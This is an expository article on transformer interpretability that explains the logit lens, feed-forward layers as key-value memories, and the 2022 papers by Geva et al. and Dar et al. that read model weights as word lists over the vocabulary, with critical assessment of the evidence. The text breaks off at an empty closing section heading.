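# Reading transformer feed-forward layers as updates over the vocabulary: Geva et al. and Dar et al., 2022

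## The logit lens and feed-forward layers as key-value memories, 2020 to 2021

Vocabulary projection is a way of reading the inside of a language model as words. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, changes those lists through a stack of layers, and turns the last list into a score for every word that could come next. Vocabulary projection applies that last step to numbers from elsewhere in the network to see which words score highest. Two 2022 papers applied the method to the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every text. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) read the output weights of single neurons as lists of related words. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended this to all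 the weights.

Both papers build on two earlier ideas. The logit lens, introduced in an August 2020 blog post, takes a model's final step, which converts its internal state into scores over the vocabulary, and applies it to intermediate results. A paper that appeared four months later treats the feed-forward part of each layer as a key-value memory.

### The parts of a transformer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes each part of the transformer, the standard design for large language models. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector of d numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2) and passes it through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. The vector changes as it moves through the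 stack, and its value x at a given layer is called the hidden state of that token position.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention mixes information from other positions in the text into the current one. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

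Each part computes an output and adds it to the hidden state, so the hidden state is a running sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Models also rescale the vector at each layer to keep its numbers in a steady range (layer normalization), but most of the mathematics below leaves this step out.

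The model makes its prediction using the output embedding matrix E, which has one row e_w for each token w. The dot product of e_w and the hidden state x is the token's logit, or raw score, and it is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which yields probabilities that sum to 1. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's probability relative to any other token's by about 2.7. In GPT-2, the same matrix also supplies the vectors for the input tokens.

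### The logit lens

The model applies E to the last hidden state, but the hidden states of all the other layers have the same length, so they can be multiplied by E too. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this with the largest GPT-2. The procedure takes the hidden state x after some layer, normalizes it, computes E x, and applies softmax. The result is a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens, as if the model had stopped at that layer. The method needs no training or labelled data.

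The results made sense surprisingly often. Very early layers tended to give nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. A fairly good guess had usually formed by around the middle of the 48 layers, and later layers refined it. The model's final top choice often ranked high even before it reached first place. One test passage was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" at intermediate layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma (the true word was "billion"). After "an aut", it showed "oreceptor", which later gave way to the correct "oregressive".

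Since the first vector is the current token's embedding and the last one encodes the next token, nostalgebraist expected the layers to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. Instead, the current token seemed to vanish after the first layer. An addendum qualified this result, because the measure of difference was asymmetric and the jump was smaller when measured from the input's side. Some input tokens also kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is still near the top of a list of 50,000. In a test sentence that repeated the word "plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but it appeared through the lens only in the last few layers, so the information must have been somewhere the lens did not reach.

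The trick is not guaranteed to work. One can imagine a network with identical behaviour in which each layer first rotates the hidden state arbitrarily. No information would be lost, but multiplying the hidden state by E would produce gibberish. The post gives two reasons why training might avoid this.

The first reason is the residual connection. A layer adds its output to x, so to rotate x by a matrix R it would have to output Rx − x, cancelling the old vector and writing a new one. Keeping the same coordinates is much easier. The second reason is weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favors many small steps in a fixed direction. If one layer needs a weight of 1 to make some change, ten layers that each make a tenth of it need weights of 0.1, and the total penalty falls from 1 to 0.1.

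This argument concerns agreement between layers and does not imply that any single coordinate has special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying the same rotation to every matrix that touches the residual stream would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The logit lens would still work, because E would be rotated too.

Some evidence suggests that the architecture is not the whole explanation. Seven months before the post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, tried nearly the same thing on BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. They fed each layer's hidden states to BERT's output layer and counted how often it returned the input token. In most variants, the intermediate layers scored above 80%. BERT-large did much worse than BERT-base, especially in its earlier layers, although both have residual connections and layer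 normalization. Kao and colleagues concluded that these structures alone cannot guarantee the effect, and left its cause open. A reader later pointed out this earlier work in a comment on the logit lens post.

nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a caveat: the method extracts one kind of information from the hidden state, and other information may sit there that token scores do not express. A hidden state has to serve later layers as well as the final prediction. The lens also assumes that intermediate states already have the format the output layer expects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this a critical limitation, and other researchers have since built corrected versions.

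### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The logit lens shows what the model would predict after each layer, but not how the layer changes the prediction. Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied this question for feed-forward layers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, posted in December 2020 and presented at EMNLP in 2021. They chose these layers partly because most earlier studies had looked at attention, even though a typical transformer layer has twice as many feed-forward parameters (8d²) as attention parameters (4d²).

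Without its bias terms, the feed-forward layer is

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

Here f is the non-linear function, and K and V are the two weight matrices, each with d_m rows of d numbers. Row i of K is the key k_i and row i of V is the value v_i, and together they belong to one neuron. The dot product x · k_i measures how well the hidden state x matches the key, and f turns this into a coefficient, m_i = f(x · k_i). The layer multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results, so FF(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … over all d_m neurons.

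A neural memory has almost the same formula:

MN(x) = softmax(x Kᵀ) V

The key-value design goes back to *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015), which described a network that answered questions about short stories. The network stored each sentence as a pair of vectors, compared the question with the first vector of every pair, turned the matches into weights with softmax, and returned the weighted sum of the second vectors. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) observed that replacing ReLU with softmax and removing the biases turns a feed-forward layer into attention over a fixed set of vectors.

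They then built a transformer without feed-forward layers, whose attention could also draw on learned key-value pairs that stay the same for every text. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, it matched a conventional transformer's 0.98 bits per character with 114 million parameters instead of 209 million. A variant that kept separate feed-forward layers and only replaced ReLU with softmax performed worse than the merged design.

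The analogy is nearly exact as algebra, but it doesn't show that a layer has stored anything, because any two-matrix network without biases fits the formula, including one with random weights. The two designs also differ. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so raising one lowers others, whereas ReLU computes each neuron's coefficient independently. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that can produce negative coefficients, which reverse the effect of their values, as Geva and colleagues note in their 2022 paper. The 2015 network stored sentences from the story it was given, while a feed-forward layer's keys and values are weights that no longer change after training.

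The 2020 paper's main claims are two conjectures about trained models: a key responds to a particular pattern in the preceding text, and its value represents the distribution of tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

### Testing the keys

Geva and colleagues tested both conjectures on a 16-layer model by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli. The model was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and had a vocabulary of about 270,000 words. Each feed-forward layer had 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536 keys across the model.

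Geva et al. randomly sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in all, and computed each key's coefficient for every beginning of every sentence in the training data. For example, "I love dogs" has three beginnings: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 beginnings that triggered each key most strongly. They described any pattern that occurred in at least three of these beginnings and classed it as shallow (a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a shared topic).

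The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 per key on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9. For example, one key in layer 1 responded most to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upward, more of the patterns were semantic, such as that of a key in layer 16 whose examples all concerned television shows but had no particular wording in common. Some patterns combined both kinds, such as that of a layer-6 key for military text ending in "base" or "bases".

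An automatic test on 1,600 keys was consistent with this division. Removing the last token of a triggering example changed the coefficient more than removing the first. The effect of removing the last token was weaker in the upper layers, as expected if keys there depend less on the exact final word.

Only one annotator judged each key, though, and the threshold of three rests on the argument that such repeats would rarely occur by chance. A larger concern is that the patterns describe only the 25 sentence beginnings that activate each key most strongly, a small part of the key's activity. In a later experiment in the same paper, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron is active on a comparable share of all inputs, which here means millions of sentence beginnings.

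### Testing the values

Geva and colleagues converted each value vector v_i into a probability distribution over the vocabulary by computing softmax(E v_i), where E is the output embedding matrix. This is the logit lens applied to a stored weight vector instead of a hidden state. The probabilities mean little in themselves, because the coefficient m_i scales the value up or down when the model runs. The ranking of the words is more robust, because multiplying by a positive coefficient doesn't change it.

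They then compared each value's top word with the word that came next in the training example that most strongly activated its key. If the second conjecture holds, the two should often agree. They almost never agreed up to layer 10, but agreement rose quickly from layer 11, to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word chosen at random from the vocabulary.

That comparison somewhat overstates the result, since some words are much more common than others and a guesser who favoured frequent ones would easily beat 0.0004%. A rate of 3.5% also leaves more than 96% of the neurons without a match, though requiring the exact top word for a single example is a severe test. The next word's rank in the value's list also improved through the layers, so the trend does not depend on exact matches alone.

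Some neurons did fit the description closely. Among the 100 values with the most confident top word, 97 came from layers 11 to 16, and 46 had a top word that matched the next word in at least one of their key's 50 strongest examples. For one value in layer 15, the top word was "part", which came next in 92% of its key's 50 examples (as in "owing in large part"). For another, the top word was "jail", which came next in 4%.

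### From single memories to a prediction

Even if a few upper-layer neurons each store a next word, a layer's top word usually comes from the sum of many values rather than from looking up a single one. In a test on 4,000 sentence beginnings from held-out text, the top word of the layer's whole output differed from the top word of every one of its 4,096 values in at least 68% of examples at every layer.

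In the exceptions, where at least one value's prediction matched its layer's, the predicted word was a common one such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and 43% of the inputs were shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may cache very frequent continuations in single neurons.

In their 2021 paper, Geva and colleagues also followed the residual stream from layer to layer by multiplying it by E, which is the same method as the logit lens. In about a third of the examples, the model's final word already ranked first in the bottom few layers, and the share rose steeply from layer 10. Neither this paper nor the 2022 paper on promoting concepts lists nostalgebraist's post in its references. The 2022 paper credits the 2021 paper with reading any layer as a distribution over words. Dar and colleagues cite the post in a footnote as the origin of the residual stream view.

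### Two questions the paper left open

Multiplying a value by E assumes that the value and E use the same coordinates. Geva and colleagues, who made this assumption, called it naive and suggested that agreement might be near zero in the lower layers because those layers use different coordinates. But they saw no obvious reason for a network that only looked up values and added them together to change coordinates, so they suspected that an interaction with attention was involved.

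The experiment cannot settle whether lower layers share the output's coordinates, because agreement could also be low if a lower layer shared them but wrote something other than the next word for the layers above to use. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found that most layers of a small GPT-2-style model write almost at right angles to the output directions.

A feed-forward layer usually left the top word of the residual stream unchanged, even though the layer's own top word was different. When the top word did change, the new one was rarely the feed-forward layer's top word and tended to be a third word instead. In 100 such changes at the final layer, 66 led to a word of distant meaning ("people" became "same") and 34 to a related one ("later" became "earlier"). Geva and colleagues conjectured that the feed-forward layer works by "veto", pushing the top candidate down so that one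 of the runners-up replaces it.

Counting top words cannot confirm this. Suppose the residual stream gives "dog" a logit of 5.0, "cat" 4.8 and "jail" 0. A layer that adds −1 to "dog", 0 to "cat" and 1 to "jail" puts "cat" in the lead by lowering "dog", which is a veto. A layer that adds 0 to "dog", 0.5 to "cat" and 3 to "jail" also puts "cat" in the lead, but without lowering any of the three words. In both cases the layer's own top word is "jail". Distinguishing the two cases requires the scores that individual neurons give to the leading word, which Geva, Caciularu and colleagues measured in 2022.

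## Geva et al., March 2022: each feed-forward neuron promotes a set of words

In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues used the formula for the feed-forward layer to derive the score that a single neuron gives to a single word. They then had graduate students read the highest-scoring words of 280 neurons, and measured whether the strongest neurons raise or lower the leading word.

### The score of a word

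The feed-forward layer adds m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … to the hidden state x. Multiplication by E is linear, so the new logits are the old logits plus a separate contribution from each neuron:

E(x + m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …) = E x + m_1 E v_1 + m_2 E v_2 + …

Take one neuron i and one token w. The neuron's sub-update, m_i v_i, adds m_i (e_w · v_i) to the token's logit. Softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns this addition into a multiplication:

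exp(e_w · x + m_i e_w · v_i) = exp(e_w · x) × exp(m_i e_w · v_i)

The left side is the token's unnormalised probability, which softmax divides by the total over all tokens. Each sub-update multiplies it by exp(m_i e_w · v_i). The dot product e_w · v_i involves only weights, so every neuron has a fixed score for every token in the vocabulary. The coefficient m_i depends on the text but is the same for all tokens. The fixed scores therefore rank the tokens, and the coefficient sets how strongly the neuron affects them on a given input.

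A toy model with three tokens and two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let x = (0.5, 1), v = (1, 0.1) and m = 2.

| Token | Row of E | Logit before | Score m e_w · v | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| coffee | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 1.64 | 2.24 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| which | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

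The neuron promotes drinks, and "tea" overtakes "which". But "which" loses most of its probability even though its score is positive. The sub-update multiplies the three unnormalised probabilities by 7.4, 5.2 and 1.2, and their total by 4.0. A token gains probability only if its factor is larger than the total's, which here requires a score above about 1.4.

The 2022 paper gives a simpler rule, that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative score lowers it. This is true of the unnormalised probability but only loosely true of the probability itself, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 2 from every score in the example gives 0, −0.36 and −1.8, which leaves the final probabilities unchanged even though no score is positive any more. The sign of a score is therefore imperfect evidence that a neuron promotes a word, which matters for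 the promotion test below.

### Do the top words form concepts?

The formula holds for any weights, so it cannot show that a neuron's highest-scoring words have anything in common. To test this, Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer of the 16-layer Wikipedia model from their 2021 experiments, now called WikiLM, and the 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens, and classified each pattern as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). For WikiLM they also had a class for names, which make up much of its vocabulary.

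Many of the lists were easy to interpret. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another promoted "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein". In WikiLM, 55.1% of the tokens fitted a concept, as did about 37% in GPT-2. For comparison, the students also read the lists of ten random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, where the shares were 22.7% for WikiLM and 16% for GPT-2.

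Real and random vectors differed more in their kinds of patterns than these totals suggest. The students found no semantic or syntactic concepts in WikiLM's random vectors, so the only patterns there were names. In GPT-2, they marked 24.9% of the tokens from real vectors as semantic, against 4% from random ones. The remaining patterns, about 12% of tokens in both cases, were syntactic, so the real vectors' whole advantage over random ones came from words with related meanings. The random baseline is small, though, with ten vectors of 30 tokens each.

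Judging a bare list of tokens is hard, and each vector took 8.5 minutes on average. Geva and colleagues think the students missed patterns, because many tokens were rare words or fragments and some patterns required special knowledge ("villages in Europe near rivers"). The one annotation they print in full is of a WikiLM vector for positions and directions, with 24 fitting words such as "front", "aft" and "northbound". The student mistakenly left out "hind", which an automatic dictionary note had described as a kind of fish. The student also mistakenly recorded a second pattern, naming, that covers only three words, one fewer than the rules required.

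Concepts appeared in every layer, covering 40% to 70% of the tokens in WikiLM and 20% to 65% in GPT-2. In the 2021 results, the values of the lower layers almost never predicted the next word. If those layers used entirely different coordinates from E, their lists should look random. In WikiLM they did not, which suggests that lower layers write something that is readable in E's coordinates but is not yet a prediction. The evidence is weaker for GPT-2, where the lowest coverage, 20%, is barely above the 16% for random vectors.

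GPT-2 also applies layer normalization, which the derivation leaves out. Geva and colleagues compared each value vector's top 30 tokens before and after normalizing the vector. On average, 64.5% of the distinct tokens across the two lists appeared in both, which corresponds to about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. The overlap with random vectors was about 0%. This result supports the word lists, but the test doesn't fully reproduce the model, which normalizes the running sum rather than each value vector separately.

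The output of a whole layer was much harder to interpret than its parts. When Geva and colleagues excluded patterns of punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"), only 19.7% of the top tokens in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2 fitted a concept, slightly less than for random vectors. They take this as a reason to study neurons one at a time, but it can also count against the method, because the rest of the model receives only the sum of their outputs. They acknowledge as a limitation that value vectors may combine to produce new meanings, but argue that single vectors are a sensible first step because the number of combinations is exponential. Other limitations they list include the small scale of the annotation, a possible dependence on how a model splits text into tokens, and the restriction to models that predict the next word, which leaves out models like BERT.

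### Promotion or veto

A word can rank first because neurons raise its score, lower the scores of other words, or both. To see which happens, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 examples of held-out Wikipedia text through WikiLM and a larger, 24-layer GPT-2. In each layer they examined the ten strongest sub-updates, those with the largest |m_i| × ‖v_i‖, which is the length of the vector the neuron adds.

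They compared two kinds of event. In a saturation event, a feed-forward update moves the model's final prediction into first place, where it stays through the remaining layers. In an elimination event, an update moves the current top word out of first place. For each example, they used the update that made the top word fall furthest. The table shows the ten strongest sub-updates' scores for the rising or falling word, averaged over between 1,184 and 1,996 events of each type.

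| Model | Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Rising words got a strong push from at least one neuron. A score of 8.5 multiplies a word's unnormalised probability by about 4,900, and a score of 4.0 multiplies it by 55. Falling words got pushes of similar size in both directions, which nearly cancelled out. Randomly chosen sub-updates had little effect, with average scores between −0.2 and 0.2. Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words, and that a leading word usually loses its place because other words overtake it.

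This counts against the veto conjecture from Geva and colleagues' 2021 paper. In the earlier example, the typical elimination looks like the case where "dog" gets a score of about 0 and "cat" gains.

The test has gaps, however. The ten strongest sub-updates typically account for only about 5% of the summed lengths of all the sub-updates in a layer, so thousands of weaker ones could together still lower the leading word's logit. The table also omits the scores of rival words. If the same neurons gave most of the vocabulary a score of 1, a word with a mean score of 0.1 would be falling behind nearly every other word, which would look much more like a veto. Comparing each score with the average over the vocabulary would have ruled this out. The contrast between saturation and elimination is better evidence than the signs of the scores, since an upward shift common to all words would affect both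 kinds of event. In WikiLM even that contrast is modest, with the ten neurons together adding less than 0.1 to the winning word's logit.

Negative coefficients, which reverse a neuron's scores, are common in GPT-2. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that 87% of the neurons in the 24-layer GPT-2 had negative coefficients on average for prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Most of these neurons have weak effects because GELU never falls below about −0.17. The promotion test accounts for the reversal because its scores include the coefficient, but the word lists do not.

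### The last layers

The promotion pattern breaks down near the end of both models. Geva and colleagues tracked the leading word layer by layer and found that its mean score was zero or above until the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM. In those layers, some of the strongest sub-updates pushed the word down sharply, so the veto conjecture still has some support there. Later studies found neurons that specialise in suppressing certain words, and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that they are densest in the final layers.

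To find the source of the extreme scores, Geva and colleagues grouped each model's value vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction. A few clusters, containing 1.7% of the vectors in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM, accounted for the extremes. Some of these vectors are in the upper layers and promote very unlikely tokens, such as rare words. Others are spread over all the layers and promote very common tokens. Both kinds are active mostly when the input has at most three tokens or the next token is easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

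Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors promoting rare words just before an easy prediction carry a finished prediction through the last layers without changing it. This is arithmetically possible. A score of 10 multiplies a word's unnormalised probability by about 22,000, but a word that starts at one in a billion still ends up no higher than about one in 45,000. Geva and colleagues do not test the suggestion by removing the vectors, and they leave the interplay between feed-forward layers and attention to future work.

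### Making GPT-2 less toxic

If neurons promote concepts, switching on neurons with harmless concepts should make harmful text less likely. Geva and colleagues searched the word lists of the 24-layer GPT-2 for words such as "safe" and "peace", and picked ten value vectors in under five minutes. One promoted "thank" and "apologies", and another promoted "peaceful", "stable" and "calm". They set the coefficients of these ten neurons, 0.01% of the total, to 3 for every input.

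They tested the change on 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text, and graded the continuations with an automatic classifier, the Perspective API. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Two existing methods reduced it less. Self-debiasing, which lowers the probability of words the model associates with toxic text, lowered it to 37.2%, and a filter that blocks a list of words lowered it to 46.9%.

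The intervention raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, from 21.7 to 25.3, compared with 23.9 for self-debiasing. The reduction in toxicity also depended heavily on the choice of neurons. When Geva and colleagues instead drew ten vectors at random from those whose word lists the classifier rated as non-toxic, toxicity fell only to 52.7%, with a perplexity of 23.8. The larger reduction therefore came from concepts like safety and courtesy, not merely from the absence of offensive words in a neuron's list.

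The experiment is good evidence that the word lists predict what a neuron does to the output. It is weaker evidence about whether or how GPT-2 normally avoids toxic text, because a neuron with its coefficient fixed at 3 adds the same vector at every position, regardless of the input. Geva and colleagues warn that the method only makes toxic text less likely and should not be used in practice without further work.

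A month later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) released *LM-Debugger*, an interactive tool that shows the ten strongest sub-updates in each layer of GPT-2 and lets users switch any value vector on or off.

### Stopping early

After saturation, the top word will not change again, so the model could skip the remaining layers to save computation. Geva and colleagues tried to detect saturation from the neurons alone. For 9,000 examples, they recorded the value-vector clusters of the ten strongest sub-updates in each layer. On a new input, the model stops at a layer if the active clusters there resemble those of examples that saturated at that layer more than those of examples that saturated later.

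On WikiLM, this rule gave the same word as the full model 94.1% of the time, and in those cases it skipped an average of 3.2 of the 16 layers, or 20%. Classifiers trained on the hidden states or the layer outputs were about as good, with accuracies of 92.9% to 94.4% and savings of 18.8% to 19.4%. The strongest neurons thus carry roughly as much information about saturation as the full vectors. The savings count only skipped layers, not the computation needed to compare clusters.

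Geva and colleagues did not try the rule on GPT-2, where saturation comes later. In GPT-2, 34% of the examples needed every layer, compared with 15% in WikiLM. We can estimate from their counts of saturation events that always stopping at the right layer would save about 38% of the layers in WikiLM but only about 18% in GPT-2.

Later work has supported the observation of saturation itself. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) found that the largest GPT-2 tends to settle on its top-ranked word first, then the second, then the third. A weaker version of this order appeared in a GPT-2 with random weights, so part of it comes from the architecture rather than training. They used the finding to build a new early-exit rule, which outperformed two existing ones.

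Early exit saves less computation in newer models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an idealised stopping rule that could compare each layer's logits with the final ones. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with at most a 5% loss of accuracy, the rule skipped 4.7% of the layers in Llama 2 7B but under 1% in Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 8B. Wei and colleagues still consider early exit promising for models with more than 20 billion parameters that use all their weights for every token.

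## Dar et al., September 2022: reading all the weights, attention included

Geva and colleagues read feed-forward value vectors as word lists. The model adds these vectors to the hidden state, but it only multiplies the hidden state by many other weights, such as feed-forward keys. Dar and colleagues argued that these weights can be read as words too, and applied this reading to feed-forward keys and all the attention matrices.

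### Rewriting a dot product over the vocabulary

The vocabulary is much larger than d, so multiplying a hidden state x by E normally loses no information, and some matrix G can undo it, so that G E x = x for every x. (Dar and colleagues write vectors as rows, which makes G a right inverse.) Inserting G and E into the dot product of a hidden state and a key gives

x · k = (G E x) · k = (E x) · (Gᵀ k)

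The left side multiplies two vectors of d numbers, while the right side multiplies two vectors with one entry per token. E x is the logit lens reading of the hidden state, and Gᵀ k gives the key a weight for every token. Dar and colleagues reason that if the scores in E x are meaningful, the weights in Gᵀ k should be too. A large weight would mean that the neuron responds to that token's presence in the hidden state.

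The identity is exact, but it does not determine a single list of words, because E has infinitely many inverses of this kind. In the earlier example with three tokens, the hidden state (0.5, 1) has scores of 0.5 for "tea", 0.6 for "coffee" and 1 for "which". Its dot product with the key (1, 0) is 0.5. One valid inverse gives this key weights of 0.62, 0.48 and −0.10 for the three tokens in the same order, with "tea" at the top. Another gives −0.18, 1.48 and −0.30, with "coffee" at the top. Both reproduce the correct dot product for every hidden state, so the words a reader sees depend on the choice of inverse.

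### Why the transpose

The standard choice would be the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, which gives the first set of weights in the example. Dar and colleagues instead use the transpose, G = Eᵀ, so the key's weights are E k, the same calculation as for values. The transpose is not a true inverse, and in the example it gives weights of 1, 0.8 and 0, and a dot product of 0.98 instead of 0.5.

They accept this error because people read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens. To test how well the top entries alone preserve dot products, they drew 300 random vectors, projected them in pairs, and kept only the k highest entries of each projection. They then compared the resulting dot products with the original ones. At k = 1,000, the similarity was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudo-inverse.

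In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, the transpose also did better than the pseudo-inverse on feed-forward values when k was between 10 and 500, and the two were about equal on hidden states. With many thousands of tokens, the pseudo-inverse does better, as it eventually must, because it is exact over the full vocabulary. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse was better at most values of k, but its scores varied so much that Dar and colleagues still recommend the transpose as more predictable.

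They also offer a simpler justification, which needs no inverse. The entry of E k for a token w is e_w · k, the key's response if the hidden state were that token's embedding. The list thus shows which single tokens would activate the neuron most. This justification is easier to defend, though hidden states in the upper layers mix many things.

The transpose and the pseudo-inverse give the same ranking if E stretches all directions equally, but real embedding matrices do not. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) measured the stretching in three newer models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, E stretches the strongest direction 5.9 times as much as the next strongest, and in GPT-OSS-120B the ratio is 1.9. The two readings differ by the square of this ratio. Relative to the next direction, the strongest therefore gets about 35 times as much weight from the transpose as from the pseudo-inverse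 in Qwen, and 3.6 times as much in GPT-OSS.

### The two attention matrices

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 medium has 16 in each layer, or 384 in total. Let x be the hidden state at the current position and y the hidden state at a position the head can attend to. The head uses its query-key matrix W_QK to give that position a score of xᵀ W_QK y, up to a constant, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head then multiplies each y by its value-output matrix W_VO and writes the weighted sum of the resulting vectors.

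Elhage and colleagues described heads in this way in 2021, and multiplied both matrices out into tables over the vocabulary. Their transformers had one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In a one-layer model the head reads token embeddings directly, so the tables describe its behaviour almost completely. They also account for some of its mistakes. A head that promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also promote "bay" after "keep … in", because neither table covers all three words.

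Dar and colleagues extended the tables to deep models by inserting G and E again:

xᵀ W_QK y = (E x)ᵀ (Gᵀ W_QK G) (E y)

E W_VO y = (E W_VO G) (E y)

With the transpose in place of G, the readings are as follows.

| Weights | Reading | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | E v | The neuron promotes this token |
| Feed-forward key k | E k | The neuron responds to this token |
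| Query-key matrix | E W_QK Eᵀ | The first token attends to the second |
| Value-output matrix | E W_VO Eᵀ | Attending to the second token promotes the first |

Each attention table for GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion entries. Dar and colleagues also split each matrix into a sum of smaller pieces, 64 per head in GPT-2 medium, which resemble the key-value pairs of a feed-forward layer. But the non-linear function between a neuron's key and value ties the neuron to those two vectors. A head has no such function between its value and output matrices, so one could remix the 64 pieces in infinitely many ways without changing what the head does.

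### How strong is the evidence?

For some heads in GPT-2 medium, Dar and colleagues print the 50 highest-scoring token pairs in the value-output table. One head in layer 21 links fragments of names to whole names, such as "Hug" and "Hughes". A head in layer 20 completes phrases, such as "on" with "behalf". A head in layer 19 connects the first letter of a word to its ending, such as "G" and "vernment". Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand from the model's 384, so we can't tell from these examples how common readable heads are. The evidence for the query-key tables also consists of hand-picked examples.

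The test of feed-forward keys is more systematic. If both readings work, a neuron's key and value should often have related words. Matching keys and values did share more of their top 100 tokens than shuffled pairs from the same layer. But only about 5% of pairs had an overlap of at least 15%, and the printed examples, on topics such as months and organs, come from this group. That overlap is far above chance, since two random lists of 100 tokens would share 0.2 tokens on average. The low overlap in the other 95% does not refute the reading of keys, because a neuron that detects "owing in large" and promotes "part" need not have the same words in its key and value.

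Dar and colleagues also ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews from IMDB, a dataset for testing sentiment classifiers. At each layer, they checked how many of the hidden state's top 100 tokens also appeared among the top 100 of the most active weight vectors. The overlap was higher than with a randomly chosen hidden state. Some of this overlap is expected, because the hidden state includes the active values in its sum, and an active key is by definition one that matches the layer's input. The result does show that some of the similarity remains when only the top 100 tokens are compared.

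In another experiment, Dar et al. fine-tuned the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative, then projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. Randomly sampled changes often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This happened for the query, key and value matrices of attention and for feed-forward keys, but not for feed-forward values or attention outputs, the weights that write to the hidden state. They call this curious, since the method started with reading feed-forward values.

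### Comparing and joining models

Two separately trained models use unrelated internal coordinates, but if they share a vocabulary, each model's E can convert that model's weights into scores for the same tokens.

Dar and colleagues tested this on versions of BERT that differ only in their random starting point. They projected the weight vectors of two such models and correlated every vector in one with every vector in the other. They then averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers and computed the best one-to-one matching between layers. Each layer tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model. Without the projection, the matching looked random. This is good evidence that the vocabulary provides common coordinates. It is weaker evidence that the word lists are meaningful, because the correlations use every token and would be just as high if the top words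 made no sense to a person.

The second test joined two GPT-2 models without any training. Dar and colleagues took hidden states from GPT-2 medium, multiplied them by its E, and used the pseudo-inverse of the smaller model's E to convert the scores into the smaller model's coordinates. The pseudo-inverse was the better choice here because nobody had to read the scores. The three layers they had fine-tuned on film reviews then classified the result. The combined model reached about 70% accuracy in 3 of 11 random seeds and stayed around the 50% expected by chance in the rest. The conversion can evidently carry information about sentiment from one model to another, but not reliably.

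### What the derivation leaves out

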